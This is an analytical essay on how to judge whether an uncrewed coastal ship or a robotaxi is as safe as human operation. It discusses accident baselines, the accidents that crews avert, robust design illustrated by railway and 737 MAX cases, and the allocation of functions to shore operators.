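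Removing a ship's crew has the same effect on a larger scale. Hoem, Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2019), in *Addressing the Accidental Risks of Maritime Transportation*, cite European figures for 2012 to 2017 in which occupational accidents such as falls caused 43% of 683 deaths. An uncrewed ship would avoid almost all such accidents at sea without navigating any better. De Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda (2021), in *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea*, likewise note that these ships put fewer people at risk even if accidents do not become rarer. An uncrewed ship could therefore meet a baseline for total deaths despite a worse collision record, so the coastal ship's developer needs separate baselines for collisions, groundings and harm to people on other vessels.

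### Matching the exposure and the operational envelope

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American national rate at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 1.28 would be only 39% lower. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because the national rate counts a two-car collision once and includes freeways, where Waymo ran no driverless cars during the study period. Teoh and colleagues removed freeways from both the human crashes and the human mileage, and matched the cities and years, but could not match the time of day.

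Even in this matched comparison, the result varies by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reportability may explain part of the San Francisco result. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the four-city average rate, human drivers would have about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly.

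Earlier comparisons were much cruder. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes a 2018 study that compared 42 collisions involving Californian test cars with national crash data and concluded that automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers. But California required companies to report damage of any amount, which no human driver has to do.

Weather matters in the same way for ships. Suppose that crewed coastal ships have 10 accidents in 10,000 voyages, 5 of them on the 1,000 voyages made in fog. An uncrewed ship that stays in port during fog has 8 accidents per 10,000 voyages, 20% fewer than the crewed ships. But in clear weather the crewed ships have only 5 accidents in 9,000 voyages, or 5.6 per 10,000, so the uncrewed ship's accident rate is 44% higher than theirs in the conditions it sails in.

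The choice of exposure unit can also make a safety comparison misleading. Hoem and colleagues note that removing the crew's living quarters makes smaller ships easier to justify commercially. If two small uncrewed ships replace one large crewed ship, the same cargo takes twice as many voyages. An equal accident rate per voyage would then mean twice as many accidents on the route. People on nearby ferries and yachts would have good reason to prefer a baseline per container delivered or per year.

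### Average operators or good ones

The human rate of 4.06 is an average over careful and impaired drivers alike. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the impaired ones cover 5% of the miles and crash eight times as often as everyone else. If unimpaired drivers have a rate of 1, the average is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.35

Leaving out impaired drivers lowers the target by 26%, from 4.06 to about 3.0. Waymo's cars would still beat it, by 57% instead of 68%, but a system only 10% better than the overall average would miss it.

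The human baseline also depends on the vehicles people drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study that compared 25.3 million Waymo miles with two human benchmarks. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, it had 86% and 90% fewer. These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. A baseline measured on today's mix of vehicles will therefore be too lenient in ten years.

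Accident records seldom show whether a ship's officer was rested and competent, so a baseline from coastal accidents may partly reflect the effects of small crews and long hours. A developer who wants the stricter standard of a rested, competent officer will need evidence other than accident totals, perhaps from watching good crews at work.

### Where the human-error percentage comes from

The claim that removing the crew would remove human error often comes with a figure: people cause 60 to 90% of ship accidents.

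The percentage of accidents attributed to human error is an old figure that varies among the sources that repeat it. In 1976, a British research board blamed human error for 80% of accidents. Rousi (2024), in *Whose Mental Model?*, gives a range of 50 to 90% and credits it to a 1984 publication. Hoem and colleagues quote 60 to 90% from various studies and 75% from the insurer Allianz. Wróbel (2021) calls the 80% figure a myth in the title of his paper, *Searching for the origins of the myth*.

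Part of the variation comes from how investigators code causes. In August 2015, a cargo ship and a fuel barge collided off Scotland on a clear afternoon after converging for almost two hours. British investigators concluded that neither vessel was keeping a proper lookout, which a database would record as human error. But both vessels had radar and tracking equipment that could have predicted the collision, so a coder could reasonably blame the lack of an effective warning as well. A table that sorts accidents by type would list this one only as a collision.

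The European Maritime Safety Agency codes "accidental events", and a single accident can involve several of them. Of the 1,645 events that Hoem and colleagues cite for 2011 to 2017, human action accounts for 58% and equipment failure for 25%. The human share can vary with the counting rule, even within one set of data. In a basic breakdown of accident factors on Encyclopedia.pub, human action accounts for 67.1%, but the total rises above 81% when the human contribution to equipment failures, hazardous materials and the actions of other vessels is included.

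Even if human error were coded perfectly and found in 80% of accidents, automation would not remove that share. Accidents involving human error usually have other causes too, and software may fail in the same situations for different reasons. As work moves ashore, people there would make some of the errors that crews make now. The percentage also leaves out the accidents that crews prevented.

### What a review of real accidents found

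In *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) used official reports on 100 accidents between 1999 and 2015 to sort the causes into 21 categories, ranging from gaps in the law to an operator's slip. They then asked whether each accident would have been more or less likely without a crew, and whether its consequences would have been better or worse.

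| Type of accident | Reviewed | Less likely without a crew | No clear difference | More likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 47 | 37 | 16 |

Groundings and collisions made up 52% of the sample but 73% of accidents worldwide. Reweighting the results to the worldwide share raises the proportion of accidents classed as "less likely" to about 60% and lowers the proportion classed as "more likely" to about 12%. This is fairly encouraging for navigation, though accidents classed as "less likely" could still happen.

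For fires, however, the team expected more damage with nobody aboard in 16 of the 24 cases. On the container ship *Charlotte Maersk* in 2010, the crew and outside helpers needed more than a day to control a fire, and people had to open containers to put out small fires inside them, which no remote system could easily do.

These results are informed judgements, and the team rated only about 30% of them as having low uncertainty. It also assumed that control systems would handle most normal conditions properly. Hoem and colleagues argue that the review underrates the safety of crewless ships because it imagined today's ships with the crew taken off, whereas a purpose-built ship would have more backup equipment and need less maintenance. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess how often crews prevent accidents, because they studied only accidents that happened.

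### Adding up three groups of accidents

Hoem and colleagues divide accidents into three groups: those that happen today but that automation could prevent, new ones that automation will cause, and those that crews now avert but that will happen under automation.

Their own assessment of how the groups balance is qualitative. They rate features of an uncrewed ship, such as its sensors and control centre, as raising or lowering the risk in each group, without giving frequencies. They conclude that there is a significant possibility of better overall safety, but two of the three work at SINTEF Ocean, which helps to develop such ships. They do expect remote staff to have more trouble than a crew in averting accidents, because staff ashore cannot inspect the ship. On new accidents, they cite a review of 14 British investigations from 2005 to 2016, which found that alarm problems, poor displays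 and inadequate training contributed to accidents on automated bridges. All of these problems could also occur in a control centre ashore.

An invented example shows how the groups combine. Let *A* be today's accidents, *E* the accidents that automation prevents, *N* the new ones it causes, *V* the accidents that crews avert today, and *r* the share of *V* that the new system also averts. The new total is

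*A* − *E* + *N* + *V*(1 − *r*)

Suppose that crewed ships have 10 accidents per 10,000 voyages, that investigators blame 8 on human error, and that crews avert 40 more. Automation removes all 8 and adds 2 new accidents. The total is then

10 − 8 + 2 + 40(1 − *r*) = 4 + 40(1 − *r*)

To match the 10 accidents of conventional operation, *r* must be at least 85%.

| Share of averted accidents that the new system also averts | Accidents per 10,000 voyages | Compared with crewed ships |
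|---|---|---|
| 75% | 14 | 40% more |
| 85% | 10 | Equal |
| 95% | 6 | 40% fewer |

A system that eliminates all of those human errors but handles only three-quarters of the situations that crews now keep from becoming accidents is substantially more dangerous than the crewed ship. Someone who considered only the human-error percentage would have predicted 2 accidents.

The required share is 1 − (*E* − *N*) ÷ *V*, so it depends heavily on *V*, the number of accidents crews avert. If crews avert 20, the new system needs to avert only 70% of them, but if they avert 80, it needs to avert 92.5%. The required share also rises if automation prevents fewer of the accidents blamed on people. With *V* = 40, it rises to 95% if automation prevents only 4 of the 8 such accidents.

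However, crews also cause some of the dangerous situations they resolve, and automation might prevent those situations from arising. If 38% of the 40 averted accidents began with a human error, and removing the crew eliminated all those errors, about 25 situations would remain and the threshold would fall to about 76%. No one knows how many such errors would reappear in the control room.

### Counting the accidents that crews avert

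A count of collisions leaves out recoveries, in which crews prevent a collision after something has gone wrong. In 1991, a tanker carrying 20,000 tonnes of gas oil met a ferry with almost 1,000 people aboard in a narrow Scandinavian channel. The tanker's rudder jammed the wrong way, and the tanker swung across the ferry's path. The tanker's captain reversed the engine and radioed a warning, the ferry turned a full circle, and the ships passed 20 to 30 metres apart. Investigators calculated that if the ferry had acted 30 to 60 seconds later, a collision would have been unavoidable.

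Near-miss reports are the most direct record of such events. Shipping companies have to keep them but seldom let outsiders read them. Stig Eriksen of the University of Southern Denmark (Hansa, 2021) describes 481 near misses from one company that could have become accidents. Human presence led to the discovery of 87% of them, and human error caused 38%. He judged that an unmanned ship would have been less likely to prevent the accident in almost half of the near misses involving fire or flooding, but he saw almost no difference for navigation. However, he assumed the ship would be unmanned only on the open sea, where just 8% of the navigational near misses occurred, so the navigation result offers little reassurance about ships with no crew in coastal traffic.

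Eriksen estimates about four such near misses per ship each year. If a coastal ship made 500 voyages a year, that would be 80 near misses per 10,000 voyages, and if half would otherwise have become accidents, crews would avert 40 accidents. Both assumptions are guesses, and the reports are also biased. Because people write them, they are more likely to describe problems a person noticed than problems a machine corrected. Crews also have reasons not to report their own mistakes, and they make many small corrections without thinking of them as near misses.

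Trained observers can catch some of what the reports miss. Airlines use line observation, in which an observer sits in the cockpit on ordinary flights and records each threat and error, and how the pilots dealt with it. An observer on a ship's bridge could do the same. But at 40 averted accidents per 10,000 voyages, an observer would see one every 250 voyages on average, so observation is better for counting smaller, earlier corrections than averted accidents. Crews may also behave more carefully when someone is watching.

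A simulator can produce the rare events on demand. If hazard *k* arises *h<sub>k</sub>* times per 10,000 voyages, and crews recover from it with probability *p<sub>k</sub>*, the number of averted accidents is

*V* = Σ *h<sub>k</sub>* × *p<sub>k</sub>*

where the hazards are ones that would otherwise cause an accident. Equipment logs and near-miss reports supply *h<sub>k</sub>*, and simulator trials supply *p<sub>k</sub>*. The trials need to be large. If 18 of 20 officers recover from a steering failure, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. In the example above, a range that wide for the new system's *r* would cover everything from clearly worse than a crew to clearly better. Officers in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, which probably makes them quicker than they would be at four in the morning.

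No one has published a good count of the accidents that crews avert on a coastal route. A rough estimate, with a range that reflects its uncertainty, would still be better than leaving the term out, because leaving it out amounts to assuming that crews avert none.

### When no usable baseline exists

Sometimes accident records exist without data on exposure, such as miles driven. Most American robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Jang instead compares the share of crashes of each type. Single-vehicle crashes' share of all crashes is 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how the analysis defines a reportable crash. This comparison suggests where automated driving differs from human driving, but a fleet with a favorable mix of crash types could still crash far too often.

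Jang also uses quasi-induced exposure, which treats the struck cars in rear-end crashes as a sample of the traffic on the road. Human drivers strike other vehicles as often as they are struck, so their ratio of strikes to times struck is 1. The ratio for automated cars is 0.12, or about one strike for every eight times another vehicle hits them. If automated cars cause some of these crashes by braking abruptly, the ratio makes them look safer than they are, although Jang found no sign of this in the data.

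For ships, the problem is more often too few accidents than too little exposure, at least on a single route. If crewed ships have made 3,000 voyages between two ports without an accident, the true rate could plausibly be anything from near zero to about 10 per 10,000 voyages. Adding similar routes narrows the range but brings in different traffic and weather. Choosing a baseline can also be difficult. The *Yara Birkeland*'s owners planned it to replace lorries, so its developers could compare it with crewed ships of similar size or with the lorry traffic it displaces, but these baselines measure risks to different people.

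A company in this position can create its own baseline, but only while it still has a crew aboard. The operators of the *Marit*, for example, could log each time the two people still aboard step in, what the software was about to do, and whether staff ashore had noticed the problem. A year or two of these records would give a first estimate of how often people aboard correct a problem that the new system would have missed, though it would not establish an accident rate.

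## Why designing against human error is not enough

Designers can pursue equivalent safety by listing the mistakes people make in conventional operation and designing the new system so that those mistakes do no harm. This can work very well, but a system that tolerates every listed mistake can still be less safe than the one it replaces.

### Robust design

The term "robust design" comes from manufacturing. Lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology trace the idea to Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer who began working on telephone equipment in the 1950s. He wanted product performance to be "minimally sensitive to factors causing variability" at the lowest possible cost.

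*Targeted Variance Reduction* (2024), a statistics paper, separates control settings *x*, which the designer chooses, from noise factors *θ*, which nobody can control once the product is in use. Performance depends on both:

*y* = *f*(*x*, *θ*)

The designer looks for settings that keep *y* steady while the noise *θ* varies. This is possible only if the settings change how strongly *θ* affects *y*. Suppose a ship's drift off course is *y* = (3 − *x*) × *θ*, where *θ* is the wind's strength and *x* is an autopilot setting. Raising *x* from 0 to 2 cuts the effect of any wind by two-thirds. If the drift were *x* + 3*θ*, no setting would make the ship less sensitive to wind.

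Engineers who apply this idea to people treat human error as one of the noise factors. On the coastal ship, an interlock could keep the propeller from turning while the mooring lines are attached, and a limit on commands could block a turn sharp enough to shift the cargo. Alarms draw attention to mistakes, and redundancy provides a second sensor or a second person in case the first is wrong. The most drastic measure is to remove the person.

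*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) recommends checking the effects of an operator's actions rather than the actions themselves, except where a job requires a fixed sequence. Operators can often reach the same result in several good ways, and a check on effects allows all of them. For a ship, a limit on how close it may come to shallow water is therefore better than a limit on the rudder.

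### What automatic train protection achieved

Railways are a well-documented success in designing against human error. If a train driver misses a red signal and passes it, which the industry calls a signal passed at danger, the train can run into another. Automatic train protection continuously calculates how fast a train can go and still stop in time, and brakes if the driver does not. Britain's most common system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), is simpler. It triggers the brakes at selected signals if a train approaches too fast or passes a red light. TPWS covers only about 40% of the main-line network, mostly high-risk locations such as signals protecting junctions.

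*Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists every fatal collision, derailment and overrun from 1967 to 2019 and classifies each by whether full automatic train protection would have prevented it.

| Period | Billion train-kilometres | Fatal accidents that train protection would prevent | Other fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1986 | 8.55 | 24 | 36 |
| 1987–2001 | 6.75 | 8 | 11 |
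| 2002–2019 | 10.01 | 0 | 2 |

At the 1987–2001 rate, about 12 preventable accidents would have occurred after 2001, but there were none. The rate of other fatal accidents also fell, by 88%, so railways were becoming safer for other reasons too. If preventable accidents had fallen by the same 88%, one or two would have been expected, so zero would not have been surprising. The British accident count alone is therefore not enough to determine how much of the improvement came from train protection.

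European data separate the two effects better. ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021) reports that accidents fell by about 6% a year, while the share caused by signals passed at danger fell from 40% in the 1990s to 21% in the 2010s. These figures imply that accidents caused by signals passed at danger fell by roughly 85% between the two decades, and all others by about 62%. Evans, who also did this analysis, attributes the difference to train protection. In Britain, TPWS and other measures together cut the risk from signals passed at danger by 90%, according to *Risk assessment of the Chiltern train protection strategy*.

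Train drivers still pass signals at danger, and the number of these errors rose over the three years to 2023/24, according to *Train operations* from RSSB, Britain's rail safety body. RSSB's *Signals Passed at Danger* reports that the risk is far below its level in the early 2000s, although the decline has levelled off in the last 10 to 15 years. This is robustness in Taguchi's sense, because drivers keep making the mistake but it seldom causes a crash.

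Train protection is an unusually easy problem because the train runs on a fixed track towards a known stopping point, braking is nearly always the right response, and a stopped train is usually safe. None of this is true of a ship crossing a busy fjord.

### Errors and combinations that nobody foresaw

A safeguard covers the errors its designers thought of. If they foresee the errors behind 80 of every 100 accidents and prevent 90% of those accidents, 8 accidents from foreseen errors and 20 from unforeseen errors remain. The 72% reduction is a large improvement, but more than two-thirds of the remaining accidents come from errors nobody has prepared for.

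Designers may also foresee each problem but miss what happens when several occur together. Twenty possible faults and conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, far more than a project team can examine in detail.

A collision near Talerddig in mid-Wales on 21 October 2024 involved a combination of this kind. The line is mostly single track, with loops where trains pass each other, and its signalling system continuously supervises train speed. The driver of a westbound train braked for the loop, eventually with the emergency brake, but the wheels slid. According to Railnews (2025), the train ran through the loop onto the single line and hit an oncoming train at a combined speed of 50 km/h. One passenger died and four people suffered serious injuries.

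*Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, found that grip on the rails was low, though not exceptionally low for October. Designers had prepared for slippery rails by giving the train two systems that put sand under the wheels, but a blockage had disabled the automatic one, according to Railnews' *Welsh train in fatal collision had blocked sanders* (2024). Newswav's *Train crash could have been avoided if driver had used emergency system* reports that the driver could have operated the other by hand, but told investigators that it had "not occurred to them". Automatic braking can make up for a driver's failure to brake, but it cannot help a train whose wheels have no grip.

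### Errors that move to other people

Automating a task means the operator can no longer get it wrong, but it creates new tasks for others. Ahvenjärvi's *The Human Element and Autonomous Ships* cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote in 1995 that an automatic device shifts dependence from the operator to the people who design, install, test and maintain it, and that they make mistakes too.

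Ahvenjärvi gives examples from crewed ships. On one ferry, a navigation computer kept controlling the speed after a sensor failure left it without a speed measurement. On another ship, a clutch failed on one of the two main engines, and the automation set the propeller blades to zero thrust even though the other engine was still running. In December 2001, the ferry *Isabella* ran aground in a storm with 820 people aboard because of a quirk in the autopilot software that none of its deck officers knew about.

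He considers this type of error the most dangerous because it concerns abnormal situations, which are hard to test. The experts who write the requirements may overlook a situation, leaving a programmer who is not a navigator to decide how the ship responds.

Maintenance and scheduling also matter. Railnews reports that the Talerddig train with the faulty sander should have spent the previous night at a depot in Crewe. Safeguards can also fail in ways that leave traffic unprotected. In September 2026, RAIB began a preliminary examination of such a failure, known as a "wrong side failure", in the train control system near Welshpool, on the same line.

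Ahvenjärvi also expects crews on nearby ships to change their behaviour. Just as drivers with parking sensors gradually stop checking their mirrors, officers who learn that an uncrewed ship behaves predictably may start to exploit this when they meet or pass it. For example, an officer might cut across the coastal ship's bow, expecting its software to slow the ship down. If the software failed to detect the officer's vessel, investigators might blame any accident on the officer's error, even though the officer would not have tried the manoeuvre with a conventional ship.

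Moving errors into the design phase has advantages. Designers can work without the pressure of an imminent collision, and colleagues can check their work. Software does not wear out, and a correction can fix an error permanently. However, any error that remains may be on every ship in the fleet. It is also hard to establish whether designers or operators cause more accidents. Bainbridge noted that people who had collected data on designers' errors were reluctant to publish them, partly because investigators disagree about where an error began.

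### Recoveries that disappear with the errors

People also prevent accidents, and the threshold for matching a crewed ship's safety depends heavily on how many of those accidents the new system can also prevent. Safeguards can reduce that number even when a person stays in control, because restrictions that stop an operator from making a mistake can also stop them from carrying out an unusual rescue.

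In the 1991 near miss between a tanker and a ferry, the tanker's captain reversed the engine after the rudder jammed. An interlock that prevented sudden reversal to protect the gearbox would have blocked only careless commands on most days, but in this emergency it would have blocked one of the actions that prevented a collision.

An override can restore some of this freedom. The operator might hold down a separate switch to exceed the engine limit, accepting the damage. But if the limit often gets in the way of normal work, operators will get used to overriding it, and it will no longer prevent many mistakes. The designer has to set limits that operators rarely need to exceed.

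Removing the crew takes away their flexibility and creativity, which Ahvenjärvi considers the obvious strengths of human operators. Ahvenjärvi mentions two situations that could defeat preprogrammed software: several sensors failing at once, and pirates interfering with communications. Such interference might also cut off staff ashore just when the ship needs their judgement.

### The work that automation leaves behind

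Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean a result opposite to the one expected. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them every task the designers don't know how to automate. Operators can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little thought given to supporting them in that work.

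Taking over from automation is one of the hardest of these jobs. Something has probably already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but has had little practice and faces extra work because of the emergency. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator ashore who receives an alarm from one of several ships has no such preparation.

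Good automation can also hide a developing fault. An autopilot might compensate for a failing steering system by applying more and more correction, keeping the ship on course until it can apply no more. Bainbridge therefore argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. On the coastal ship, the display should show both the course and how much correction the autopilot is applying to hold it.

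She found a similar problem in training. Companies teach operators to follow procedures and then rely on them to improvise when the procedures do not fit. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get so little experience from ordinary work.

Removing operators to improve safety was a popular idea when Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about the problems of automation in 1983. Strauch, a retired accident investigator, recounts in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) that many people called for it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argues that the problems Bainbridge described remain unsolved. Since 1983, experiments on monitoring and skill loss have tested parts of her argument.

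Bainbridge established that an operator's performance in conventional operation is a poor guide to how well the same person will do after automation has taken over the routine work. A developer who assumes that a former ship's officer will respond as well from a control room as on a bridge therefore needs evidence. Her argument does not imply that automation makes a system less safe overall. She did not measure accident rates, and airline flying became both much more automated and much safer in the decades after her paper.

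### Fallback states that create new danger

Many robust designs depend on the system stopping when it cannot continue. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but pointed out that an aircraft in flight cannot shut down. A ship is somewhere in between. If it loses power 300 metres from shore and drifts towards land at half a metre per second, it will run aground in ten minutes.

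The San Francisco robotaxis that blocked a street and a tram line in 2022 were operating in the conditions their developers had designed them for. Thieme and colleagues suggest that driving to a parking space before stopping would have been less disruptive. They also note that even with nobody inside the cars, a crash or blockage could lead to deaths if it keeps people from reaching a hospital or leaving a dangerous area.

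In a more serious case in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved to pull over to the side of the road, as programmed, and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over would have been a reasonable response to a minor collision, but the software had misclassified this one.

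Fallback states can also overload the people who are supposed to end them, so a design that works when one car needs help may fail when many do. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and a number of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that so many requests arrived at once that answers were delayed.

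The designer has to compare the accidents a safeguard prevents with those it causes. Suppose that in every 10,000 voyages, an automatic stop prevents three collisions but halts the ship 200 times, often unnecessarily. If one stop in 100 leads to an accident, the safeguard causes two accidents and prevents three, a small gain. If one stop in 50 leads to an accident, it causes four and makes the ship less safe. Making the software more cautious can therefore increase the risk, especially in a narrow channel.

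### How safeguards interfered on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS to make it handle like earlier 737s when the nose was unusually high. MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the measured angle was too steep, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

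Several protective features made the situation harder for the crews. The false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots seemed to have several problems at once. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down adjustment of the tail. Boeing had bypassed this protection for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling back. The crews could still disable the system with a pair of switches, but in its safety analysis, Boeing had assumed they would recognise the fault and react within seconds.

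The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault on the same aircraft. With an off-duty pilot also in the cockpit, the crew used the stabilizer trim cutout switches and landed safely. Recovery was possible, but a design is not safe if it depends on every crew finding the answer in time.

Veitch and colleagues cite the two crashes as examples of badly designed interaction between people and automation, but they were also failures of robust design. Boeing's revised software makes the aircraft less sensitive to a fault because it compares two sensors, normally acts only once per event, and leaves the pilots enough control to counteract it. Similarly, each new safeguard for the coastal ship needs an analysis of how it could fail and how it affects the other safeguards.

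### Why human reliability analysis fits supervision poorly

Developers who accept that people remain part of the system may try to put a number on how often they fail. Human reliability analysis does this for defined tasks. The analyst breaks a job into steps, gives each step a basic error probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as time pressure or poor displays:

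*p* = *p*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> × …

Suppose an operator who follows a written procedure closes the wrong valve once in 1,000 attempts. If confusing labels multiply the error rate by five and time pressure doubles it, the estimated rate with both is one in 100. A plant where operators carry out the procedure every week can eventually check this estimate.

Supervising a ship has few steps of this kind. The operator might have to notice, without being prompted, that the software has mistaken a kayak for a wave. The chance of noticing depends on what else is happening, how many ships the operator is watching and how trustworthy the software has seemed so far. These influences interact. A quiet shift leaves more time to think but can make people less alert.

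Improving the software can change human performance. Suppose that the software needs help 100 times in 10,000 voyages and operators fail to provide it 2% of the time, which causes two accidents. A new version needs help 10 times, but operators now have less practice and fail 10% of the time, which causes one accident. The new version is still safer, but an analyst who assumed that operators would still fail 2% of the time would have predicted 0.2 accidents, a fifth of the actual number.

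Thieme and colleagues conclude that existing methods often account too little for automation and may suit simple, repetitive tasks that people will no longer perform. Strauch describes a similar weakness in older models of human performance. One assumed that operators would remember each subtask and carry it out in the right order. These methods also tend to leave out successes that no procedure describes, such as an officer's improvised rescue.

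Human reliability analysis is still useful for the parts of the job that have defined steps, such as responding to a specific alarm. Thieme and colleagues consider newer methods based on human cognition a suitable starting point for the rest, and suggest drawing on the nuclear industry's long experience with control rooms. But Veitch and colleagues note a lack of data on how people ashore interact with autonomous ships, and better methods cannot make up for that.

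### Designing for resilience

Resilience is the capacity of people and machines together to adapt to events that the designers did not foresee. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and other safety researchers developed resilience engineering in the 2000s to strengthen that capacity. They study how people keep complicated systems working every day as well as how accidents happen. According to Hollnagel, a resilient organisation must be able to anticipate problems, monitor what is happening, respond to it and learn from it.

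An operator on the coastal ship might anticipate trouble and delay departure because a sailing race is about to fill the channel. Another might respond to a strange radar picture by slowing the ship before any alarm sounds. Both would use information and authority that a purely passive backup operator might not have.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's criticism to human factors engineering, which relies mainly on training, procedures, design and automation. It argues that these remedies, too, can make the original problem worse. For example, a company might add another procedure after each incident until operators can no longer find the one they need.

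Veitch and colleagues applied resilience to the design of a control centre for uncrewed ships at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They held one workshop with six academics from different fields and another with thirteen participants, including specialists in space control rooms and automated cars. They also observed staff supervising a driverless bus and air traffic controllers working at a remote tower centre. Some of the controllers turned on sound from the airport to hear the aircraft engines, which persuaded the team that sound matters in remote operation. The team then built models of the control room and designed a full-size version with a simulator, for one operator supervising one ship.

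Designing for resilience means treating the operator as a source of safety and working out what that person needs to provide it. This could reveal needs that a list of possible errors would miss, such as hearing the engine. However, there are serious objections to relying on resilience when claiming that an autonomous system is as safe as a human-operated one.

Resilience is hard to measure, because anyone who writes a test for an unforeseen event has already foreseen it. People may also call a successful improvisation "resilience" and an unsuccessful one "human error", which would make the concept impossible to refute. Bainbridge partly answers the testing problem by noting that a trainer can know about a simulated event when the trainee does not. Assessors could ask people outside the design team to write surprise scenarios, then record how often operators recover and how long they take.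 These tests would cover only surprises that somebody had imagined, but they would be much better than calling a system resilient without testing it.

People also improvise badly, as the driver's failure to think of the manual sander at Talerddig shows. Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, but are less effective under time pressure. Ahvenjärvi adds that people adapting to automation can learn risky habits, and cites the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket in 1995. Supporters of resilience can reply that designers control some of these conditions, since they can provide earlier warnings, better information and regular practice with unusual equipment. This is a good reply for problems that develop over several minutes, but such measures do not help much when a failure leaves the operator ten seconds to respond.

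Finally, a design study is not evidence of safety. Veitch and colleagues did not measure whether anyone performed better using their design. They acknowledge that the operators they were designing for did not yet exist in working control centres, and only one experienced ship's navigator took part in the larger workshop. They recommend tests with seafarers, which their simulator would allow. For instance, a researcher could compare how quickly operators detect an engine fault with and without sound. Until such results exist, the coastal ship's developer can use the study for ideas but should not cite it as evidence of reduced risk.

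### The parts of robust design that remain necessary

How fast a failure develops largely determines how much a designer can leave to people. Bainbridge argued that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the system. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time with well-practised responses, while automation carries out any actions they could not complete in time. Operators can work out what is wrong only if the system can safely keep running for several minutes.

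The coastal ship therefore needs automatic backup steering in case its rudder jams near rocks. The backup should have its own power supply and sensors so that one fault cannot disable both systems. Interlocks are still useful for tasks with a fixed order, such as releasing the mooring lines before departure. So are limits on speed and distance from shallow water, provided that an operator can deliberately override them in an emergency. The ship also needs alarms that report when these safeguards fail.

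Removing the crew needs a stronger justification than any of these measures because it eliminates every recovery they could have made on board, while an interlock usually blocks only one kind of action. The developer has to show which of those recoveries software or staff ashore can make instead, and count the loss of the others in the estimated risk.

The developer also has to decide what happens when a safeguard is out of order. The ship's safety case may depend on working backup steering, just as the train's protection against slippery rails depended on a working sander. The simplest rule is to make working safeguards part of the operational envelope, so that a ship with faulty backup steering stays in port even if this disrupts the timetable.

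## Deciding who does what, and whether there is time to hand over

Software, people ashore, or both must do every safety job that a crew would do on the coastal ship. Some jobs will be handed over during a voyage, and for those the developer must also show that the person taking over has enough time to do them.

### Allocating the functions

The developer first lists what crews do for safety, which means watching them at work as well as reading their job descriptions. The next step is to divide the voyage into modes, such as open coast, busy channel and lost data link. For each function in each mode, the developer then names who detects a problem, who decides what to do, who acts and who checks the result. Part of a first draft might look like this:

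| Function | Mode | Detects | Decides | Acts | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding other vessels | Open coast | Software | Software | Software | Operator, after an alert |
| Avoiding other vessels | Busy channel | Software and operator | Operator | Software | Operator |
| Fighting an engine-room fire | Under way | Smoke detector | Operator | Gas system | Operator, by camera |
| Answering radio calls | Data link lost | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
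| Dropping the anchor | Power lost | Software | Software | Nobody | Nobody |

The last two rows have obvious gaps, and the first has a less obvious one. In that row, the operator checks only after an alert, so nobody is looking for vessels the software has missed.

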